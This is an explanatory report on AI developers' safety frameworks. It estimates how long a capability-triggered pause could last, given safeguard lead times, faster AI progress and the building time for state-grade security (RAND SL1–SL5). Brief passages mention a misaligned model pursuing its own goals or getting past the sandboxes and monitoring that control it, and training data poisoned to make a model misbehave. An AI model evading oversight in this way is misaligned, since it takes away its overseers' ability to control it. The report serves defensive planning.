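# Safeguard lead time as a de facto pause in AI development

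## How a required safeguard can stop AI development

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies that require work on a model to wait if the model becomes dangerous before the protections against that danger are ready. The wait lasts until the missing protection works, so its length isn't set in advance, and no government orders it. The length depends on how early the company began building the protection and on the protection's lead time, which is the time from the decision to build it until it works. A company that starts late may have to stop development for a year or more. If it starts early enough, it loses no time, and people outside the company may never notice that the rule applied.

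A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. Examples include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model and can retrain it to remove the restraints that the developer built in. Developers therefore need two kinds of protection. The first governs how the model is used, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content). The second is security, which keeps outsiders and disloyal employees away from the weights.

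### The if-then rule

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to levels of model capability. If a model reaches a given level, the matching safeguard must be in place, and work must pause until it is. These levels are called capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines one as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that makes a model meaningfully riskier under the existing protections and so calls for stronger ones. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards required at that threshold are a pair of standards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), one covering use of the model and the other covering theft of its weights.

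A safeguard can be a written argument as well as a technology. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company required ASL-3 security and a written case, with evidence, that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

The rule dates from 2023. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea as a "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic credits METR's framework as the model for its own. Anthropic's first version took effect on September 19 of that year, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example policy, written from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, that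 any company may copy.

The wait for a required safeguard begins when a developer either finds that a model has reached a capability threshold or fails to show that it has not. Anthropic undertook to test its models and show that each one was far enough below the threshold. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It warned that this could lead to a substantial period in which no model is demonstrably close to the threshold and yet Anthropic cannot rule the risk out. OpenAI acted on a similar basis in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" the most dangerous class of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and tightened its controls at once.

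### What has to wait

A rule of this kind can stop a company from training a model further, using it internally, or releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safety measures along nearly the same lines, into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The effect on development depends heavily on which activity the rule covers. A developer that cannot release a model loses sales but can still train a stronger one, whereas a ban on training stops it from advancing. A ban on internal use falls between the two, because the company's engineers could otherwise use the model to speed up work on its successor.

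The table sets out the conditions in Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025 and in the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adopted in April 2025. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm.

| Activity | Anthropic, at its first weapons threshold | OpenAI, at High | OpenAI, at Critical |
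|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Waits for ASL-3 security | Needs security controls | Halts (see below) |
| Internal use | Waits for ASL-3 protections against misuse | Waits only for hacking ability, and only if the use is large-scale | Needs safeguards whatever the release plans |
| Public release | Waits for ASL-3 protections against misuse | Waits for safeguards | Waits for safeguards |

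From 2023 until it removed the pause commitment in February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate protections were in place. Deployment included use by its own employees, so training, internal use and external release were all conditional, though not all on the same safeguard. If the security standard was missing, Anthropic would monitor the capabilities of any new model during training, and once they matched those of the model that had triggered the requirement, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". According to a footnote, training could continue if the security standard was met, even with the misuse protections unfinished. This makes sense because a partly trained model can be stolen but has no customers who could misuse it.

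To keep a wait short, Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as the required safeguards but were quicker to set up. Examples were blocking some of the model's answers or moving the weights to a small isolated network that met the standard. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic was to withdraw the model or, where the gap was in security, delete the weights. It expected this to be rare but still promised exercises to prepare staff for a pause.

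OpenAI's conditions at High are narrower. For biological and chemical capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. For hacking ability, it added safeguards against a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, before any large-scale internal use. OpenAI was concerned that such a model might get past the sandboxes and monitoring used to control it. For the ability to speed up AI research, the table of thresholds lists only security controls. OpenAI uses the word "halt" in that table only for Critical.

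At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this means the halt ends when OpenAI has written down what it needs, which could take weeks, while building the safeguards could take far longer. But systems at Critical also "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", so OpenAI must first decide what would be sufficient and then have it in place while development continues. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at Critical. Similarly, Anthropic expected to need "ASL-4" standards at its higher thresholds but had not yet explained what most of them would contain. A developer in this position has to allow time for designing a safeguard as well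 as building it.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far, but one got there first. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document in August 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical for hacking ability. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development.

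### The same safeguard, begun early or late

An invented example shows how much depends on when work on a safeguard starts. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have the same rule that once a model reaches a certain threshold, they may not train it further or release it without a particular safeguard. The safeguard takes 18 months to build. Both developers reach the threshold in September 2028.

Alder began building its safeguard in January 2027, 20 months before the trigger, and had it working by July 2028. When the trigger comes, Alder moves its models to the stricter regime. It has spent money and engineers' time to comply with the rule, but it loses no training time. Birch starts building on the day of the trigger. Its safeguard won't work until March 2030, and it can't develop its model further until then. Birch therefore pauses for a year and a half, although nobody there decided that a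 pause of that length was wise.

The two companies have identical policies, so nobody could tell from the policies alone which one would stop. The length of Birch's 18-month wait depends on how hard the safeguard is to build, not on how dangerous the model is. A modest danger would delay Birch longer than a grave one if the safeguard against it took longer to build.

If the rule covered only release, Birch would lose 18 months of sales, but its researchers could keep working. By March 2030 it might have a much stronger model than the one it was waiting to sell, and that model might have passed a further threshold that requires another safeguard.

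In August 2026, after OpenAI had held up some training runs to improve their security, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, described the kind of wait Birch discusses. She said that however long it takes to bring the runs up to the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

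On paper, both frameworks lean towards Alder's approach. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Anthropic believed its safeguards were achievable given enough investment and "advance planning", and in October 2024 it published an outline of the ASL-3 protections its teams were already building for more capable models. The time a promise like OpenAI's provides depends on how far ahead anyone can predict that a system will cross a threshold. A few months' notice would be plenty for a new set of classifiers, but of little use for security able to withstand the most capable states, the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL5.

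### Pressure to build, or a promised pause

Supporters of the if-then rule had different aims for it. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that took effect in February 2026. The first aim he lists is to put pressure on companies. A company that has publicly called a model with capability X unsafe without safeguard Y will be embarrassed to be caught without Y, so its managers will put people and money into developing it. The commitment does not have to be unbreakable to create this pressure. Karnofsky also hoped that lawmakers would find it easier to require safeguards that companies had already tried, and that testing for specific dangers would bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few developers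 far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat, but none of his aims depended on it.

He wrote this while defending the removal of the pause commitment, so he had a reason to play down how much the pause had ever mattered. But the record from 2023 mostly supports him. In its introduction to the idea, METR already suggested that careful developers leave themselves an exception. If reckless competitors raced ahead and nothing else had worked, careful developers might in some scenarios continue too, provided they told their boards and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

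Many people nonetheless read Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Some of them thought the promise was the valuable part. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, give two reasons why its removal worried them. The first is that the commitment made deploying a model without adequate protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, which is close to Karnofsky's own point about embarrassment. The second is that a real pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and it might have moved others to act on a problem that no single developer can solve. They argue that a published report admitting to high risk would not get the same reaction if the company deployed the model anyway.

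They did not put much weight on the promise being kept. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, they note that the policy made an exception if competitors failed to match its safeguards, and they ended up more favourable to the new policy than they had been at first. But their argument about signals shows how the two views differ. A signal requires a visible stop, whereas pressure acts before the trigger and, if it works well, leaves nothing to see afterwards.

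The two camps would judge Alder and Birch in opposite ways. For Karnofsky's purpose, Alder is the success because the rule got a safeguard built that might otherwise have come late or never, and the trigger passed without disruption. The pressure failed at Birch, where nobody started work even though the company had been subject to the same rule for years. Someone who valued the rule as a conditional pause would be glad that Alder's model is well guarded but disappointed that the trigger provided no extra time and no warning to anyone else. Birch would provide both, as long as it is still willing to obey its own rule in the seventeenth month.

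## Calculating how long the wait lasts

Alder and Birch had the same rule and the same safeguard to build, so how long each waited depended only on when it started building. The formulas below were worked out for this report from a few definitions and do not come from any developer's policy. L is the safeguard's lead time. H is the head start, or how long before the trigger the developer begins building. D is the hold, or the wait for the missing safeguard.

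When the trigger comes, the developer has already been building for H months, so L − H months of work remain. If that number is negative, the safeguard was ready early and nothing has to wait. So for a single safeguard:

D = max(0, L − H)

where "max" means the larger of the two values. Alder's hold is max(0, 18 − 20), which is zero. Birch's is max(0, 18 − 0), which is 18 months.

A developer's head start, H, cannot exceed its warning time, W, which runs from when it can first see that it will need a safeguard until the trigger. Even a developer that starts at the first sign therefore faces a hold of at least max(0, L − W). If Birch could have foreseen its trigger 14 months ahead, four months of its hold were unavoidable and the other 14 resulted from starting late.

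### Several safeguards at once

Most thresholds require more than one safeguard. If separate teams build them in parallel, the hold lasts until the slowest one works. Suppose a developer needs classifiers that take 4 months, a staff vetting programme that takes 10 and a secure building that takes 24, and it starts all three a year before the trigger. The hold lasts 12 months because of the building, and finishing the classifiers in half the time would not shorten it.

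If each job has to wait for the one before, the lead times add up. The same three jobs in sequence take 38 months, and the same one-year head start leaves a hold of 26 months. Real programmes mix the two patterns. OpenAI has to specify its safeguards for Critical capability before it can build them, so those jobs run in sequence. In chip security, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tells developers to involve chip makers while a chip's architecture is still open to change, because the security features take years to develop. A developer can put up the building while it waits for the chips, but installing them has to come afterwards.

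### Why starting early by the average isn't enough

Nobody knows a lead time exactly in advance. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, and the developer begins 12 months before the trigger, which equals the average lead time. If the work takes 18 months, the hold lasts 6 months. If it takes 6 months, the safeguard is ready 6 months early and there is no hold. The expected hold is the average of the two cases, (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 months. It is above zero because a hold can't be negative, so an early finish can't offset a late one. To rule out a hold, the developer has to start at least 18 months before the trigger.

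An uncertain trigger has the same effect. If the safeguard takes exactly 12 months but the trigger is equally likely to come six months early or six months late, the expected hold is again three months. If the lead time and the trigger both vary independently in this way, the average is still three months, but it all comes from the one case in four where the build is slow and the trigger is early. Work then stops for a year, while in the other three cases there is no hold.

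Adding parallel safeguards lengthens the expected hold, since every one of them has to be on time. With two independent safeguards, each equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, a 12-month head start avoids a hold only if both take 6 months, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected hold is 4.5 months, up from three with a single safeguard. With four safeguards it is about 5.6 months. One advantage of building safeguards in sequence is that a quick first job can make up for a slow second one. Two such jobs take 24 months on average, and a 24-month head start leaves an expected hold of three months, the same as for a single safeguard with a 12-month head start.

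### Faster progress shortens the warning

Warning time depends on how far away the trigger is and how fast models are approaching it. The usual measure of speed is METR's time horizon, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. Counting only models released since 2024, it estimated 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling "roughly every four months", faster than the earlier trend of every seven months.

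Suppose a developer can see a trigger coming three doublings ahead. It has 21 months of warning if each doubling takes seven months, but only 12 if each takes four. If the safeguard takes 24 months to build, the faster doubling raises the shortest possible hold from 3 months to 12, even though the safeguard is no harder to build.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Shortest hold if the safeguard takes 24 months | Shortest hold if activation takes 6 months |
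|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 21 months | 3 months | None |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| About 3 months (METR, since 2024) | About 9 months | About 15 months | None |

The last column is for a developer that has already built the slow parts of the safeguard and only needs to switch it on, which takes what is called the activation time. The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is aiming for a six-month activation time for security at RAND's highest level. With three doublings of warning, a six-month activation would cause a hold only if progress sped up to a doubling in under two months. But somebody has to pay for the slow parts well before the warning arrives.

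Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that warning times may be shrinking further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

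The length of a hold depends heavily on where the pace falls in that range. Suppose a trigger would have been 21 months away at the earlier pace and the safeguard takes 24 months. The shortest hold is then about 5 months at 1.1 times the earlier pace, 9 months at 1.4 times, 13 at 1.9 and 17 at 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow the range.

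It is also unclear how much further the acceleration can go. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that a doubling of speed unconstrained by a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but he thinks such a shortage could still limit the acceleration later.

### What a doubling leaves out

Task length is only a proxy for the thresholds that frameworks use. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so results on them are weak evidence of how close a model is to helping a novice make a biological weapon. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, Anthropic's threshold for research automation is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and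 by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that they appeared to have already reached it, based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her and notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If Cotra is right, anyone who relied on the August assessment had at most about three months' warning.

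Even as a measure of software skill, the horizon has problems that carry over into W. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. A developer that set its trigger at a particular task length could therefore misjudge its warning time by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by more than eight months if it doubles every seven.

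Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, at about four minutes, so some of the rapid doubling since 2024 probably came from the range where difficulty barely rises. The 89-day figure may therefore be a poor guide to the next three doublings.

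Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend doesn't describe real work. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, developers have more warning than the table suggests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate rose even though the tasks were twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at this modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. These figures don't settle the question, because high reliability may be improving more slowly than occasional success. If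 so, a framework triggered by what a model can sometimes do would give less warning than one triggered by what it does dependably.

Poor measurement alone can use up warning time if failing to rule out that a model has reached a threshold counts as a trigger, as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in spring 2026. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If a developer's tests can't tell a model at the threshold from one a doubling below it, the trigger comes a doubling early. At four months per doubling, that cuts the warning from 12 months to 8 and lengthens the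 shortest hold from 12 months to 16.

### Partial holds, and holds that cost nothing

A partial hold, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, stops only some of a developer's workloads. The work lost is roughly the length of the hold multiplied by the share of work that stops. If a 10-month hold idles 60% of a company's computing power, the company loses the equivalent of six months of work. The true loss is smaller if the company can move the idle chips to permitted work, and larger if the permitted work depends on what has stopped.

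Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the company is moving at twice its earlier pace, it would move at about 1.2 times that pace without the assistance. During a year-long ban on using AI internally, it would therefore lose nearly five months of progress at today's speed, even if every training run were still permitted. A real hold would probably slow progress less, because it would cover only the newest model and staff could go back to the previous one.

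Some holds cause no delay. Suppose the rule covers only release, and the trigger comes while the model still needs seven months of training and testing. A hold of up to seven months then delays nobody, while Birch, with its 18-month hold, would lose 11 months of sales. The delay is max(0, D − R), where D is the length of the hold and R is the time the developer would have needed anyway. The same formula applies to a hold on training if the next run is already waiting for an unfinished data centre. So a developer can report that it obeyed its rule for half a year even if the hold didn't delay it, and outsiders would need to know its original schedule to tell whether it did.

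### Which lead times AI can shorten

If AI speeds up the approach to a threshold, it might also speed up work on the safeguards. This is plausible for software, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. According to The Indian Express, by the time METR visited in the autumn, users of the best internal model estimated their own gain at around twelvefold, while the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

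Much of the gain on individual tasks evidently doesn't carry over to the finished result. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. The gain also varies by type of software. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A developer has to fit its classifiers into those serving systems.

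None of these figures covers construction or chip design. Thiergart and colleagues say developers must plan secure facilities and hardware procurement years ahead. Anthropic, which has good reason to be optimistic about what AI can do, lists chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the factors that could limit AI progress. It also says that even AI able to build its own successors would not necessarily change industrial production immediately.

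Suppose a 24-month safeguard consists of 9 months of software and design work followed by 15 months of construction. If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the total falls to 18 months. Speeding up that part further cannot bring the total below 15 months. If the two parts run in parallel, the safeguard takes 15 months with or without AI's help.

Now suppose AI doubles the pace of both model development and software work. If a classifier system takes 12 months to build and the developer has 12 months of warning, both fall to six months and there is still no hold. If a secure facility takes 24 months to build and the developer has 24 months of warning, the warning falls to 12 months but construction still takes 24. A developer that could have avoided a hold by starting construction at the first sign now has to stop for at least a year.

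## How long the required safeguards take to build

The 24-month facility in these examples is invented. According to the main sources, state-grade security, which should stop theft by state-backed attackers, takes years to build. They seldom give a number, but the list of what a developer would have to build and a target date are both public, and together they give a rough lead time.

### RAND's five levels

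In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. The report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
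| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights, background checks, a security team of at least two dozen |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Separate machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
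| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, hardware and software only from extremely trusted sources |

The attackers in the SL4 row can each run such operations more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that a leading state cares about most, and RAND defines it more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at those levels can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

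RAND doesn't give a building time for any of the security levels in its chapter on them. In its conclusion, it writes that some of the work needed for SL5 "may require years to implement". The five-year lead time that people often quote for SL5 doesn't appear in RAND's chapters on attackers and security levels, its conclusion, or its detailed list of measures.

The work grows with each security level. Much of SL1 and SL2 consists of settings, policies and ordinary good practice. SL3 starts to change how researchers work, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. At SL4, a developer can no longer rely on software alone for its most critical protections and may have to rearrange its data centres. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the requirements. It also thought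 popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review, so a developer would have to do a great deal of work to secure them or write its own.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" because parts of it didn't exist. It believed that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. One missing part was a sealed, tamper-proof device that would store a model's weights and answer queries but be unable to release the weights. Similar devices already guard some of the world's most sensitive encryption keys, but RAND knew of none built for AI models. It also expected developers to need help from the national security community to complete SL5.

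The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 has also done everything required at SL1 to SL4. RAND generally recommends getting one level working well before spending on the next. A developer that followed this advice at every level would do the work in sequence, so the lead times would add up. But RAND makes an exception for an organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years. It may need to start on the slow measures from the higher levels while it is still finishing the lower ones.

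The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer could therefore implement every measure on the list and still face disagreement about whether its pause should end.

### What a developer would have to build for SL5

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is more useful for estimating lead times, because this first version covers only the parts of SL5 that are slow to build. They warn that developers can't retrofit these capabilities at short notice. They don't give a separate figure for each part, but the parts differ a good deal in why they are slow and in the prospects for catching up later.

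The protected network is air-gapped, meaning it isn't connected to any outside network. Developers would train, study and internally use their most sensitive models on it. Several sites can share the network through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The model weights are kept in smaller enclaves inside the network. These run only tested and cryptographically signed code, so a researcher can't try out a few lines of code on the spot.

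Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, which protects models because they are so large. RAND gives an SL3 example of the same idea, in which a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. A compressed copy or part of the model might be enough for a thief, so RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. With a tenfold reduction, copying would still take about 28 years. The method fails if a model becomes small compared with the output that people legitimately need from it.

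A developer could probably install such a limit fairly late. Deciding where to put the computers is harder. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another, so people have to carry large transfers on encrypted storage devices. A company that spreads one training run across several data centres would need either one very large site or a different way of training. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, synchronising the sites once a day by physical delivery. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states. A developer that chose its sites without considering these constraints may be unable to fix the problem with equipment.

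**Shielded facilities.** The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding highly sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and all equipment must be wired. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals from which a skilled eavesdropper can recover data, so the rooms need shielding against radio signals and separate treatment of the power supply. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Offices where engineers connect to the protected network must also meet the building rules.

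Construction sets the lead time here. The draft calls for builders to engineer the shielding into the structure as far as practicable, and for security to influence the choice of site and the layout. A developer could add shielded racks later, but wrapping a working data centre in an unbroken barrier is a much bigger job. A company that breaks ground now, however, may be building to a specification that changes, because Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

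**AI chips.** In an ordinary server, a main processor controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so an attacker who takes over the main processor can reach the weights. For SL5, the AI chip must be secure without relying on the main processor. It must block that processor from its memory, reject unsigned code, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist being physically opened. Commercial chips don't do all of this yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the main processor to isolate memory and check code, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

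Developers can't add these features to chips they already own. If a chip is designed without them, developers have to wait for a later generation and then replace their hardware. Progress has been slow. In 2024, RAND noted that existing protections for data in use on AI chips didn't cover physical attacks. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was important and thought a good version was feasible in the near term. In March 2026, with a newer generation of chips on the market, Thiergart and colleagues found that manufacturers were still leaving physical attacks out of the threats they design against.

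Developers may be able to close one of the gaps without the manufacturers' help. An attacker might combine operations that are each permitted into a sequence that leaks data. A developer could block this by allowing only programs it has already checked for such leaks, though this would make its own software more complicated.

**Vetted staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rescreens staff in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months.

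Much of the personnel security work can start late, and the draft allows provisional access under extra controls while checks are under way. Getting legal powers may be the slow part. A private company can't investigate people as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against attackers of this class. Government help might require classified contracts or a new law, and a company can't control the timing of either. Privacy law in California and Illinois may also limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

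Putting everyone through the existing government clearance system would also be difficult. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given the previous May, that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry. She also pointed out that a large share of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens and that companies may be unable to replace those in critical positions.

An attacker who can alter a component before delivery can bypass most of the other defences. The draft therefore requires developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security terms down to subcontractors, and inspect important parts, and it suggests X-rays as one inspection method. Developers can start inspecting new deliveries at any time, but equipment already installed is harder because they would have to go back and inspect or replace it. Thiergart thinks there isn't enough time to move the whole supply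 chain to the United States, so she wants other controls to compensate for foreign parts.

The draft also treats incoming data as a supply that an attacker could tamper with. It requires all outside data to wait in a separate area until it has been screened for material that could make the trained model misbehave. The separate area is easy to build, but screening good enough to catch a sophisticated attacker doesn't exist, and Thiergart and colleagues say it will take research breakthroughs that may not come. RAND avoided measures that depended on new research, but its report covered only theft of the weights. The draft also covers sabotage, so it includes a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet in full.

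### A lead time of roughly two to four years

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. That May, Thiergart described it as a group of about 40 people who wanted US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 its technical side had 100 members, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, and it was aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its six-month activation time applies to developers that have already built the slow parts.

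In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues say that keeping this date within reach "requires starting now". If that means there is no time to spare, the slow parts would take roughly two to four years, since March 2026 is 22 months before the beginning of 2028 and 45 months before the end of 2029. Activation could add up to six months.

This is a loose estimate, and the real figure could easily be higher. The dates are a goal set by people who want the work done, and nobody has published a construction schedule. Some parts depend on chip makers, legislators or research results, any of which could be delayed. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably three years late, though she thought it could still succeed.

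Even as it stands, the estimate is longer than the likely warning. With 12 months of warning, as in the example of three four-month doublings, a developer that waited for the first sign before starting on SL5 would face a hold of 10 to 33 months, not counting activation. That fits Karnofsky's judgement that state-grade security would require a pause. A developer could avoid a pause only if it had built the slow parts before the first sign appeared.

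Completing SL5 would also leave public release on hold, though training could continue. The network in the draft has no publicly accessible parts, so a model on it can be trained and used inside the company but can't answer customers over the internet. Release would have to wait, perhaps until someone built the sealed devices that RAND had in mind. Thiergart and colleagues designed the network mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. A developer whose income depends on selling its newest model would have a strong reason not to activate SL5 until it had to.

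### A government programme

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, thinks that if US security suddenly depended on protecting the country's AI systems against hostile states, the country would still be years away from doing so. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes that the US government lead the work. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others over two to three years. Defence research agencies would fund better chip security and tools for rewriting insecure software, and government hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter.

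The two to three years are for this coordinated effort, and are not an estimate of how long the secure data centres would take to build. The data centres would come in stages. The government would first study whether it could convert existing buildings or had to build new ones. It would then set up small pilot facilities and, if they worked, build full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national energy laboratories. Because each stage depends on the one before, the lead times add up, and the full-scale facilities might well not be ready until after the three years.

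The pilot facilities would be useful sooner. They could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch, and Nevo suggests using them in an emergency to house a model that turns out, after training, to need much stronger protection. A developer without SL5 could move such a model into a pilot facility and keep using it there, so the developer would have to pause only training. The size of the facility would limit how much it could use the model, and several companies might need the space at the same time.

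Nevo argues that building these facilities early gives the country an option and doesn't in itself slow AI down. That is true of the construction itself, but it requires a government willing to pay tens of billions of dollars for something it may never use at full strength. Nevo doubts that a data centre this secure will be built without government support, because companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

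### How far developers have got

Companies don't announce which RAND level they have reached, so outsiders depend on informal estimates. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that most of the leading developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and some companies were far behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and offered no evidence that others could check. She also gave the talk more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026, and some developers may have moved up since then.

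Commercial AI chips fell short of the draft SL5 standard's requirements in March 2026, so no developer that depended on them could have met the standard then, however much it had spent on buildings and staff.

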